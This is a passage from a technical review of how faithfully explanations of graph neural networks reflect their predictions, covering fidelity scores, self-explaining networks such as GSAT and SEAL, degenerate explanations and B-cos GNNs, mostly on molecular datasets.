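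Random deletion also treats a motif as a set of separate edges. It often cuts one bond of a ring or leaves a single oxygen atom disconnected, and the resulting graph may be as far from the training data as one with the whole group removed. The paper's evidence that its samples stay in distribution comes from BA-2Motifs, whose graphs are not subject to chemical rules.

### Fine-tune on random deletions, or complete the graph

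In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng and colleagues criticise robust fidelity, which Zheng and Shirani also worked on. They point out that a fragile classifier can fail even after a small change, and that a tenth of a very large explanation is still a lot to remove. They combine the two repairs by fine-tuning the network once on inputs with random parts missing, then deleting random portions of the explanation, but never more than was missing during fine-tuning. The deletions used for fine-tuning don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak its choices.

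Their tests don't need a planted answer either. They add increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation and check whether the score falls. The table shows the results for necessity on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, with explanations from GradCAM. A correlation of −1 between noise and score is ideal, and a positive value means that noisier explanations tended to score better.

| Score | Correlation |
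|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | 0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.99 |
| Robust fidelity | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 |

This was the hardest of the image tests, and robust fidelity did as well as F-Fidelity in several others. The experiments used images, time series and text, so they don't show how well F-Fidelity works on molecules. F-Fidelity also scores a fine-tuned network instead of the original, though training on random deletions probably changes the network's reasoning less than training on deletions of the most important edges.

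A newer approach adds structure to the explanation subgraph instead of changing the network. In *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Salehi and Schafir (2026) attribute the problem to explanation subgraphs having different numbers of nodes and structural patterns from training graphs. They construct "proxy graphs", which keep the explanatory information but resemble the original data, and report better explanations on several datasets. For a nitro group, a proxy might be the same group attached to the rest of a plausible molecule.

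This could make the comparison between fragments and scattered bonds fairer, since the network would receive a graph of normal size in both cases. But the added part can also influence the output. If most plausible additions to a nitro group contain bromine, a network that relies on bromine will still predict "mutagenic", and the prediction will be wrongly attributed to the nitro group.

### Does training on the explanation help with new kinds of graph?

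*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) proposes the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which evaluates explanations without deleting anything. It uses the explanations to train a new network, then tests that network on graphs unlike its training data. If the explanations identify the true causes of the label, the new network should generalise better.

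They sort a dataset by a property such as molecular weight and divide it into four quarters. They then train a network on one quarter, with a penalty on its gradients at nodes outside the explanation, much like the penalty in XIGL. Testing takes place on the other quarters. The score is the percentage gain in balanced accuracy over a network trained without explanations:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

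An improvement from 0.80 to 0.84, for example, gives an EGS of 5%. The study trained 11,200 networks across four datasets, four types of GNN and eight explainers.

With known answers as guidance, the gains for GAT networks on MUTAG ranged from 2.7% to 10.4% when the quarters differed in molecular weight. Most explainers also improved the network on MUTAG, but by much less, and Input × Gradient made it worse in two of the four cases. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because, for each quarter, Zhang and colleagues report only the largest gain among the other three. If guidance had no effect and each result were equally likely to go up or down, the largest of three would be positive seven times out of eight.

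A high EGS is evidence that an explanation is true of the data, as the fourth view requires, but not that it is faithful to the original network. If that network relied on bromine, a faithful explainer would direct the new network to bromine and probably lower its accuracy on new molecules. An explainer that always highlighted nitro groups, without examining the original network, would score higher.

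EGS also can't fairly compare unrestricted explanations with restricted ones, because it turns both into motifs first. Zhang and colleagues take the most common connected subgraph in each explainer's output and mark every copy of it in the positive graphs, so two important bonds at opposite ends of a molecule can't form a single explanation. On their dataset of planted triangles, the common subgraph was often a three-node path. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node as important and the penalty had nothing to act on. Many explainers therefore scored exactly zero, whatever edges they had originally selected.

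## Whether a self-explaining network uses the subgraph it shows

Fidelity scores are hard to interpret because they depend on graphs with deleted edges. Self-explaining networks seem to avoid this problem. Their classifier predicts from the extracted subgraph, so the explanation looks faithful by construction, with no need to check it by deleting edges.

There is also a theoretical reason to want such a design. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They prove that for an ordinary GNN that never maps different inputs to the same output, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's label is the whole graph. This explanation is useless because it is the same whatever the network has learned.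 A network that predicts from a selected part of the graph could in principle have a more informative one.

### GSAT: drop edges at random and keep the ones that matter

GSAT (graph stochastic attention), which Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, is the standard example. A GNN first computes a vector for each node. A small network then turns the vectors at the two ends of each edge $i$ into a probability $p_i$. During training, GSAT keeps each edge with that probability, drops it otherwise, and predicts the label from the thinned graph $G_S$. The loss is

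$$-\log P(Y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_i D(p_i), \qquad D(p) = (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r} + p\log\frac{p}{r}$$

where $r$ is 0.7 by default. The second term limits how much information about the graph gets through. It is zero when every edge has a probability of 0.7, because the dropping is then the same for every edge. Raising one edge's probability to 1 costs 0.36, and lowering it to 0 costs 1.20. An edge that doesn't help the prediction therefore drifts towards 0.7, while an edge rises towards 1 if losing it at random would do more harm than the penalty. In nitrobenzene, keeping the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds for certain costs 0.71 (before multiplying by $\beta$), and keeping all nine bonds costs 3.21.

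The explanation consists of the edges with the highest probabilities. GSAT doesn't require them to be few or connected, so it can show two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule.

Miao and colleagues argue that training the explainer and the classifier together is better than explaining a finished network. Thinned graphs are out-of-distribution inputs for a network trained on whole graphs, but GSAT trains its classifier on them. On MUTAG, PGExplainer's explanations were good in the first five to ten passes through the data but got worse as its loss continued to fall. GSAT's AUROC on that dataset was 99.6, against 60.9 for PGExplainer and 62.0 for GNNExplainer, though these scores measure only plausibility. On Spurious-Motif with a 90% bias, GSAT classified 53.1% of the test graphs correctly and DIR 39.9%, which is good evidence that GSAT relied less on the shortcut.

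Miao and colleagues also offer a guarantee. Suppose every graph contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ that determines the label through an invertible function. Then $G_S^*$ maximises

$$I(G_S; Y) - \beta I(G_S; G)$$

for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1, where $I$ is mutual information. "Invertible" is a strong condition, because the label must also determine the subgraph. All mutagenic molecules would need the same causal part, which rules out a dataset where both nitro and amino groups count. The theorem also allows for noise in the labels, but with noise it fails at $\beta = 1$. Selecting nothing then scores 0, and $G_S^*$ scores less than 0.

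### How the rest of the graph reaches the classifier

GSAT's classifier receives more than the explanation, because an edge with a probability of 0.7 still gets through in most training passes. Azzolin and colleagues count such soft scores among four ways the rest of the graph can influence the prediction. The readout may also pool the vectors of all atoms, including those outside the explanation. Some networks add a virtual node linked to every other node, which mixes information from inside and outside the explanation.

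The remaining route is through the extractor's node vectors, which some classifiers take as input instead of the raw atoms. These vectors contain information about neighbouring atoms. In the counting network from the first section, the vector for the ring carbon next to the nitro group includes a count of the nitrogen after one step. If the explanation showed only that carbon, the classifier would still receive information about the nitrogen.

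The table shows the effect of closing some of these routes in GSAT and in RAGE, another self-explaining network. Motif2 is a synthetic dataset with planted motifs. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Network | Motif2: accuracy | Motif2: faithfulness | BBBP: accuracy | BBBP: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 92 | 61 | 79 | 27 |
| GSAT, readout limited to explanation | 92 | 63 | 80 | 33 |
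| GSAT, exact zeros outside explanation | 53 | 24 | 71 | 31 |
| RAGE | 83 | 64 | 82 | 33 |
| RAGE, readout limited to explanation | 85 | 66 | 84 | 33 |
| RAGE, exact zeros outside explanation | 85 | 65 | 84 | 46 |

Limiting the readout helps a little. Scores of exactly zero help RAGE on BBBP but severely hurt GSAT on Motif2, probably because gradient descent works poorly with them.

These results fit earlier findings by Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), whose paper *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* identified limitations in both self-explaining networks and the measures of their faithfulness. According to *Reconsidering Faithfulness*, the 2023 study found that the classifiers seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations.

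One problem with the usual necessity scores is that they don't penalize explanations for including irrelevant edges. If each edge of an explanation is deleted with a fixed probability, the chance of deleting the one edge that matters is the same whether the explanation has five edges or 50. Azzolin and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges. If they delete two, the important edge is among them 40% of the time in a five-edge explanation but 4% of the time in a 50-edge one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations on Motif2 from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fidelity+ barely changed (18 and 21), while their own score fell from 54 to 34.

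### The right subgraph doesn't guarantee a stable prediction

Leaks matter most for the fourth view, because training on a stable subgraph is meant to keep predictions accurate in new settings. An extractor might always select the nitro group, which is the true cause, while a weakened signal from bromine still reaches the classifier. In a laboratory where bromine is common among harmless molecules, the predictions would then shift even though the explanation is still right. Azzolin and colleagues prove more generally that if the selected subgraph is perfectly stable but not strictly sufficient, the prediction isn't stable.

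They also bound how much the average probability of the correct label can change between familiar and new data. The bound grows with the errors in the selected subgraph and with the influence of everything outside it. Researchers usually evaluate only the errors in the selected subgraph.

For three networks, each tested on three synthetic datasets, the average probability changed less when the explanations were better, as expected, with a correlation of −0.83. But the correlation is based on only nine data points, and the measure of explanation quality combined faithfulness with agreement with the planted motif, so we can't tell how much faithfulness contributed.

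Changing the architecture gives more direct evidence. In a network called LECI, tested on coloured handwritten digits, limiting the readout to the explanation raised accuracy on new data from 26% to 58% and faithfulness from 48 to 58. Also closing two more routes raised accuracy to 75%. The same three changes lowered accuracy on LBAPcore, a set of molecules, from 71% to 59% and faithfulness from 43 to 21. The explanation scores tended to be similar across the whole molecule, so there may have been no small part worth isolating.

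Even if the classifier uses only the selected subgraph, the prediction can still depend on the rest of the graph, because the extractor reads the whole graph. A change outside the explanation can make the extractor select a different subgraph, which can change the prediction.

### The smallest subgraph with the same prediction

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, ask which subgraphs these networks would select if training worked perfectly. Their answer is what they call trivial explanations. For a network $g$ and a graph $G$, a subgraph $R$ is a trivial explanation if

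$$g(R) = g(G)$$

and no smaller subgraph of $G$ gets the same prediction. They prove that, for GSAT and several similar networks, the loss is at its minimum exactly when every explanation is trivial. The proof assumes perfect accuracy, a classifier that labels any graph correctly, and an extractor that is certain about every edge. With GSAT, each selected edge then costs $\log(1/r)$, or 0.36, and the others cost nothing, so the cheapest explanation is the one with the fewest edges.

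Small explanations can hide what the network computes. Suppose one classifier outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another outputs "yes" if every node has an edge. Both output "yes" for a triangle. They also output "yes" for a single edge with its two nodes, so that edge is a trivial explanation for both. The two classifiers share a trivial explanation on every graph where they agree, so collecting explanations from thousands of such graphs wouldn't help a reader tell them apart.

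The problem is worse for "no" predictions. Suppose a graph has three nodes, two of them joined by an edge. The second classifier outputs "no" because the third node is isolated, so a reader would expect the explanation to show that node. But any of the three nodes, shown alone, has no edge and also gets a "no", so all three are equally good trivial explanations.

Trivial explanations can also have zero faithfulness. If a graph has several edges and any one of them is enough for the classifier's prediction, deleting the displayed edge doesn't change that prediction. The edge's necessity is therefore zero, and so is any harmonic mean that includes necessity. This is the same problem as with the two nitro groups. The term "zero faithfulness" makes the explanation sound worse than it is, because the displayed edge is sufficient for the prediction.

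A better standard is the prime implicant, a minimal subgraph that keeps the prediction no matter which parts of the original graph one adds back. For the classifier that requires every node to have an edge, two edges of the triangle pass this test, but one edge fails because adding the third node without its edges changes the prediction.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the two kinds of explanation coincide when the label depends on whether a motif is present. If a network calls a molecule mutagenic whenever it contains a nitro group, a complete nitro group is both the smallest subgraph that gets that prediction and a prime implicant. The theorem covers only molecules that contain the motif, and for a non-mutagenic molecule any single atom is a trivial explanation.

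For tasks that aren't about motifs, prime implicants can be as large as the graph and are intractable to find in general. Azzolin and colleagues therefore add a second channel to the network. One channel is an ordinary self-explaining GNN, and the other is a linear model that sees only the sum of the node features:

$$g_2(G) = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u \in G} x_u\Big)$$

A small logic-based network combines the two. Users can read the weights $W$ as a rule, such as "more red nodes than blue", which a subgraph can't express well.

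On synthetic tasks, two versions of this dual-channel network used the channels that suited each task. When the label was the more frequent colour, they used only the linear channel, and accuracy fell to 50% without it. When the label required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, they used both channels, and removing either one lowered accuracy to between 50% and 60%. On MUTAG they used the subgraph channel and were about as accurate as the original networks (79–80% against 79%). Results were less consistent on new kinds of graph. In one test with planted motifs, the second channel lowered accuracy from 62% to 43%.

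### A subgraph that works as a code

A trivial explanation is at least enough for a correct classifier to reach the right label. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-explaining network can reach the lowest possible loss even when its explanation is not enough for this. The explanation can be unrelated to how the network made its prediction.

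Their example is a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, where the label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which don't affect the label. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node for label 0 and the violet node for label 1. The classifier only has to translate green into 0 and violet into 1. Accuracy is perfect and the explanation is a single node, but that node only encodes an answer the extractor has already computed. Swapping green and violet in both parts of the network would leave every prediction unchanged.

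Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. They prove that GSAT, CAL and three other networks can reach optimal loss with them if every graph contains a suitable node for each class and the extractor is certain about every node. GSAT's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the true subgraph maximises the objective but not that it is the only subgraph to do so. The green and violet nodes do equally well because they reveal the label and nothing else about the graph, which is what the objective rewards.

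Someone who controls the training can also plant such explanations with little or no loss of accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used networks trained this way to test faithfulness measures, since a good measure should reject nearly all of these networks' explanations. Each measure could try up to 50 altered versions of every graph. The table gives the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each measure rejected. The extension sufficiency test (EST) is Azzolin and colleagues' own measure.

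| Dataset | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Swap the rest of the graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 11 | 15 | 3 | 49 |
| Handwritten digits | 65 | 99 | 38 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 70 | 5 | 99 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 51 | 14 | 19 | 7 | 62 |

The coloured-node example shows why the older measures fail. Fidelity− keeps only the explanation. If the explanation is the green node, the remaining graph has no red or blue nodes, so the counts are tied at zero, the extractor selects green again, and the prediction stays the same. Robust Fidelity− removes edges, but the network counts nodes, so this has no effect.

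EST considers every graph between the explanation and the original:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

Here $e$ is the extractor, $g$ is now the classifier alone, and $d$ measures how far the two predictions differ. Suppose a graph has three red nodes, two blue nodes and one green node, and the network shows the green node as its explanation. Removing two red nodes keeps the green node but leaves more blue nodes than red, which flips the prediction, so the green node wasn't sufficient. The same sufficiency requirement defines a prime implicant, but EST checks only a sample of the possible graphs. With more than 50 attempts, EST's rejection rate rises to about 65%.

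Because EST takes the worst case, one out-of-distribution graph is enough to make it reject a good explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceived user. EST also can't detect irrelevant nodes or edges in an explanation, and an explanation that contains the whole graph always passes.

They then trained the networks normally, with settings that favoured small explanations, and still found degenerate explanations. SMGNN, a self-explaining network with a penalty on explanation size, classified 87% of handwritten digits correctly while highlighting background pixels. EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. The theorem does not cover DIR, because DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph, but when that share was 1%, DIR also highlighted green and violet nodes and was 98% accurate.

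GSAT did well on digit images, where it highlighted the digits themselves and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. SMGNN also did well on film reviews, where it picked out emotional words. GSAT's rejection rate of zero on the reviews is less impressive, since it returned the entire graph. On MUTAG, EST rejected 64.5% of GSAT's explanations, which tended to highlight individual atoms instead of functional groups. Some of these rejections may be wrong because the molecules were damaged, though ordinary Fidelity− also rejected about half of the explanations.

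### Rerunning the network on its own explanation

If an explanation contains what the network used, running the network on it should produce the same explanation, but often it doesn't. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why some edges drop out on the second pass and new ones appear.

The immediate cause is message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the vectors of its two end nodes, which depend on messages from the surrounding edges. On the second pass, the first mask has weakened some of those edges, so the vectors change, which changes the scores.

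On datasets with an accepted answer, however, the edges in the answer mostly keep their scores. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a definite signal to keep or drop some edges, while the scores of other edges depend mainly on their surroundings. In SMGNN, the score changes of unimportant edges correlated with those of neighbouring edges. This is only moderate support for the hypothesis, because neighbouring edges share a node, so their scores would tend to change together anyway.

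The size penalty affects how many edges get a definite signal. SMGNN minimises the prediction loss plus $\beta$ times the fraction of the graph's edge weight that it keeps. On BA-2Motifs, its accuracy was about 95–97% with small penalties, 93% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 81% with $\beta = 1$. At the strongest penalty, the important edges were at least as sensitive to their surroundings as the unimportant ones. Tai and colleagues conclude that the penalty left too little edge weight to hold the evidence the classifier needed. A code like the one using green and violet nodes could in theory have kept accuracy high, but every node in BA-2Motifs has the same input value, which makes such a code harder to find.

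Their remedy, self-denoising, lowers the scores of unstable edges. If $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's scores on the two passes, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a nitrogen–oxygen bond scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while a ring bond scores 0.85 and then 0.45. The ring bond ranks higher at first. With $\eta = 1$, the corrected scores are 0.78 for the nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.51 for the ring bond, so their order reverses.

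Self-denoising needs no retraining and adds only 4–6% to the computing time. It raised the AUROC, which measures agreement with the accepted answer, in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets. Most gains were under two points, and the largest was 3.9. Fidelity results were mixed. For one network on Mutagenicity, the sufficiency error rose from 0.37% to 1.22%, perhaps because the corrected masks differed from those the classifier was trained on. Tai and colleagues choose $\eta$ by briefly retraining the classifier on corrected explanations and checking its accuracy.

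Consistency is also no protection against degenerate explanations. Given only the green node, the extractor in the coloured-node example selects the green node again.

### B-cos networks have no extractor

In all these failures, the extractor can pass on more information than it shows. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) removes the extractor and uses a network whose output is an exact sum of contributions from its input nodes.

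They replace the usual layers with B-cos transforms. Each output of such a layer compares the input $x$ with a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1:

$$f(x) = \|x\|\,|c|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c) = \big(|c|^{B-1}\hat{w}\big)^{\top} x$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity between $x$ and $\hat{w}$. Raising it to a power weakens the response to inputs that don't match the weights. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on $x$. For $x = (4, 3)$ and $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the similarity is 0.96. With $B = 2$, the weights become (0.576, 0.768), and the two inputs contribute 2.304 each to an output of 4.608.

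Stacking these layers and summing messages between them preserve this property. The whole network therefore reduces to one weighted sum for each graph, and a single forward and backward pass gives each node's contribution. An explanation shows the nodes that contributed most, whether or not they are connected.

Groß and colleagues compared each method's top-ranked nodes with the nodes in the accepted explanation, dividing the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either. Di-Halo-Benzene is a dataset of molecules whose labels depend on which two halogen atoms are attached to a benzene ring and where.

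| Dataset | B-cos | GSAT | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The comparison with GSAT deserves some caution, because Groß and colleagues couldn't reproduce GSAT's reported accuracy on all the datasets. B-cos networks also lost some accuracy on real molecules. Their F1 score on NCI1 was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary GNN and 0.78 for GSAT.

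Groß and colleagues consider the explanations faithful by construction and didn't test this separately. The contributions add up to the output exactly, but ordinary ReLU networks allow a similar decomposition, as they acknowledge. Their argument for B-cos is that its weights align with the patterns the network has learned to respond to. The weights also depend on the whole graph, so deleting an atom changes the contributions of the others. If a nitro group contributes 2 to an output of 3, removing it won't necessarily leave 1.

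## What structural constraints cost in fidelity and accuracy

An explainer restricted to whole motifs can lose fidelity, because the bonds the network relied on may not form a motif. Building the network around fragments makes them part of the computation, but may reduce the network's accuracy.

### Why the best restricted score is never higher

Let $q(S)$ be any score for an explanation $S$ of one prediction, with higher values better. It could be the probability that the network gives to the predicted class when it receives only $S$. Let $\mathcal{A}_k$ be the set of all subgraphs with at most $k$ edges, and $\mathcal{M}_k$ the set of unions of motifs with at most $k$ edges. Every union of motifs is also a subgraph, so $\mathcal{M}_k \subseteq \mathcal{A}_k$ and

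$$\max_{S \in \mathcal{M}_k} q(S) \;\le\; \max_{S \in \mathcal{A}_k} q(S)$$

This holds for every network, score and list of motifs, so it also holds for averages over many graphs. A restriction can improve results only if the unrestricted search misses the best subgraph, if the score measures faithfulness poorly, or if recognisability is a goal in itself.

ReFine's free search is inexact. On MUTAG, it has a larger sufficiency error than MotifExplainer at a similar explanation size, even though it could have returned the same bonds, so the gap must come from how it searches or what it optimises. An exact free search would do at least as well as MotifExplainer, but a molecule with 30 bonds has about 14 million possible sets of nine, so restricting the candidates can be a sensible shortcut.

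If the score is misleading, a structural restriction may help by excluding scattered bonds that preserve the prediction only because they are out-of-distribution inputs. The alternative is to change what the explainer optimises. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradigm Shift of GNN Explainer from Label Space to Prototypical Representation Space* that matching the predicted label guides the search poorly, because several different substructures can lead to the same label. Their method, IDEA, learns a set of typical vectors, called prototypes, for the parts of graphs that determine the prediction. It removes the uninformative part of the whole graph's vector, then trains the explainer to return subgraphs whose distances from the prototypes are similar to those of the remaining vector.

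IDEA raised AUROC by 4.45% and precision by 48.71% on average, without using a list of motifs. Both scores measure only agreement with ground-truth explanations. The paper calls its move from labels to representations a first, although Zhao and Zhang added a term to the loss that compared embeddings in 2022.

### A pattern that straddles two fragments

Suppose a network predicts "mutagenic" when it finds a nitro group bonded to a carbon atom. It gives a molecule with 30 bonds a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic. In this molecule, the nitro group is attached to a six-carbon ring. The decisive pattern consists of three bonds, two nitrogen–oxygen and one carbon–nitrogen.

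Now suppose the fragmentation rule cuts the carbon–nitrogen bond, as MAGE's rule does, and the explainer restores a cut bond only when it shows the fragments at both ends. The best explanations might then be:

| Allowed explanations | Size limit | Best explanation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any subgraph | 3 bonds | Nitro group and its bond to the ring | 0.90 |
| Unions of fragments | 3 bonds | Nitro group alone | 0.15 |
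| Unions of fragments | 9 bonds | Nitro group, ring and the bond between them | 0.90 |

With a limit of three bonds, the restriction lowers the output by 0.75. Raising the limit to nine removes this drop, but six of the nine bonds in the explanation are then irrelevant. A chemist would see a nitro group on a ring and might wrongly conclude that the network's prediction depends on the ring.

Lopes Almeida and Pöhner (2026), in *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction*, found that BRICS always cuts a bond in the pattern a chemist would name first in BACE, a dataset of 1,512 molecules tested against an enzyme that researchers target in Alzheimer's disease. That pattern, hydroxyethylamine, mimics an intermediate stage of the enzyme's reaction and occurs in 52% of the 148 test molecules they examined. But in inhibitors of PTR1, an enzyme of the parasite that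 causes sleeping sickness, the characteristic ring system, called the pterin head, stayed whole in 88% of the molecules that contain it.

Lopes Almeida and Pöhner evaluate explanations by checking whether the top-ranked fragment contains a complete pattern from a list of known ones. Whichever explainer is used, at most 87.2% of the BACE molecules can pass this test. This ceiling understates how much fragmentation damages the patterns, because a molecule that has lost its hydroxyethylamine can still pass if another listed pattern survives. The ceiling for PTR1 is lower, at 78.3%, even though BRICS broke none of the listed patterns in the 23 test molecules. The five molecules that can't pass evidently contain no listed pattern.

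### SEAL adds up the contributions of fragments

Chemists have long estimated properties by adding up contributions from groups of atoms, and Cathoud, Somnath and colleagues, in *Decoding Chemical Predictions*, base an explainer for GNNs on this idea. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, build it into the network. Their design, SEAL, splits each molecule with an extended version of BRICS, then adds up the final atom vectors $h_j$ in each fragment $F_i$. A small network turns each sum into one number, the fragment's contribution $c_i$, and the prediction is the total:

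$$c_i = \mathrm{MLP}\Big(\sum_{j \in F_i} h_j\Big), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i c_i + b$$

If the nitro group in nitrobenzene contributes 2.9, the ring contributes −0.4 and the constant $b$ is −0.1, then $\hat{y}$ is 2.4, which corresponds to a 0.92 probability of mutagenicity.

These contributions would mean little if the ring's vectors already contained information about the nitro group. SEAL therefore uses separate weights for messages within a fragment and messages between fragments:

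$$h_i' = W h_i + W_{\text{intra}} \max_{j \in N_{\text{in}}(i)} h_j + W_{\text{inter}} \max_{j \in N_{\text{out}}(i)} h_j$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}(i)$ contains the atom's neighbours in the same fragment and $N_{\text{out}}(i)$ its neighbours in other fragments. The maximum applies to each entry of the vectors separately. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on the weights between fragments, summed over the layers:

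$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_l \big\|W_{\text{inter}}^{(l)}\big\|_1$$

SEAL's penalty limits only the information passed between fragments, whereas the size penalties in other self-explaining networks limit how much of the graph the classifier receives. If the penalty drove $W_{\text{inter}}$ to zero, each contribution would depend on its own fragment alone. SEAL would then give the same output for any two molecules with the same fragments, however those fragments were connected. For example, if the rules cut both side groups off a ring, the output would be the same whether the groups had been next to each other or on opposite sides.

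Musiał and colleagues tried eight values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 2, using ten-fold cross-validation. They kept the highest value whose results were not significantly worse than the best, according to a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. They chose this rule to favour separation between fragments, and it allows any loss of accuracy too small or too irregular for the test to detect with ten folds.

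### Where SEAL's fragments match the answer

The table shows the AUROC of explanations on B-XAIC, Proszewska and colleagues' benchmark of real molecules, counting only molecules that contain the relevant substructure. PAINS are compounds that tend to give misleading results in many laboratory tests.

| Task | SEAL | Best baseline | Chosen $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rings | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
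| Indole ring | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.0001 |
| PAINS | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Halogens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Phosphorus | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Boron | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Largest ring | 0.34 | 0.67 | 2 |

The baselines explained a GIN, while SEAL explained its own predictions, so differences between the two networks could also affect these scores.

Indole consists of two fused rings, and the rules don't cut bonds within rings, so the whole pattern stays in one fragment. Boron is a single atom, often inside a larger fragment that the rules can't divide. SEAL gives every atom in a fragment the same importance, so it can't single out the boron. Suppose a molecule has 25 atoms and its one boron atom belongs to a fragment of seven. Even if SEAL ranks that fragment first, the boron ties with six other atoms and ranks above the remaining 18. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (18 + 3)/24, or 0.875, almost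 exactly the reported average.

SEAL scored 0.88 on boron and 0.96 on indole at every value of $\lambda$, so the penalty didn't cause either result. Both the loss and most of the gain probably come from where the rules cut the molecules.

The rules also help explain why other single atoms caused no trouble. They separate halogens and any non-ring atom with at least four neighbours from the rest of the molecule. Phosphorus often has four neighbours, as in phosphates, whereas boron usually has three.

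Musiał and colleagues similarly explain the result for the largest ring by noting that these rings mostly occur inside larger substructures, and they add that few molecules in the dataset are positive examples. Oversized fragments alone would blur the explanation but wouldn't push the AUROC below 0.5. The score of 0.34 means that atoms outside the accepted answer usually ranked above those inside it. Yet SEAL classified the molecules almost perfectly on this task, with a classification AUROC of 0.99, so it had learned something that separates the classes even though its contributions didn't point to the ring.

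The penalty itself can reduce accuracy when detecting a pattern requires information from distant parts of the molecule, as it does for PAINS patterns. There, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 lowered the AUROC of the predictions from 0.99 to 0.95 and that of the explanations from 0.83 to 0.77. On phosphorus, the same change raised the explanation AUROC from 0.91 to 0.99, because less of the attribution spread to neighbouring fragments.

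On the benchmark's molecules without the relevant substructure, where no atom should stand out, SEAL did worse than the best baseline on all seven tasks. On phosphorus it scored 0.16, against 0.84 for Deconvolution, a gradient-based method. But a method that produces flat explanations has an advantage on this test, and Deconvolution's explanations of the positive examples were often poor.

### What SEAL costs in accuracy

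Musiał and colleagues also tested SEAL on three real properties: whether a molecule inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks down drugs; whether it blocks hERG, a channel important for heart safety; and how well it dissolves in water. The first two rows give AUROC (higher is better), and the last row gives the average error (lower is better).

| Dataset | GIN | SEAL without penalty | SEAL with chosen $\lambda$ |
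|---|---|---|---|
| CYP2C9 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 ($\lambda = 2$) |
| hERG | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 ($\lambda = 0.0001$) |
| Solubility | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.47 ($\lambda = 0.0001$) |

On CYP2C9, SEAL scores 0.05 below GIN. Most of this gap (0.03) remains without the penalty, so it comes from other differences between the networks. The additive fragments may be the cause, but SEAL's layers also differ from GIN's. Running SEAL with each whole molecule as a single fragment would help separate the two explanations.

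SEAL stayed close to GIN on hERG only because its penalty was very weak. With a stronger penalty ($\lambda = 2$), its AUROC would have been 0.81. The weak penalty lets fragments exchange information fairly freely, which makes their separate contributions harder to interpret.

SEAL matched or exceeded the GCN and GAT baselines in AUROC on hERG, but on CYP2C9 it scored 0.81, below GCN's 0.84. The paper's claim that SEAL matches or exceeds both baselines is therefore not true for CYP2C9.

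### SEAL's fidelity under the same masking

SEAL's reported fidelity is much better than that of the other explainers, but the main comparison for hERG and CYP2C9 uses different masking procedures for SEAL and the baselines. For the baselines, Musiał and colleagues set the features of the masked atoms to zero and reran the network. The SEAL scores match the appendix results for setting the contributions of the masked fragments to zero. The appendix also reports SEAL's results when its input features are zeroed instead.

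The scores below are the fractions of predictions that change when the top 10% of atoms are removed (Fidelity+, higher is better) or when only those atoms remain (Fidelity−, lower is better).

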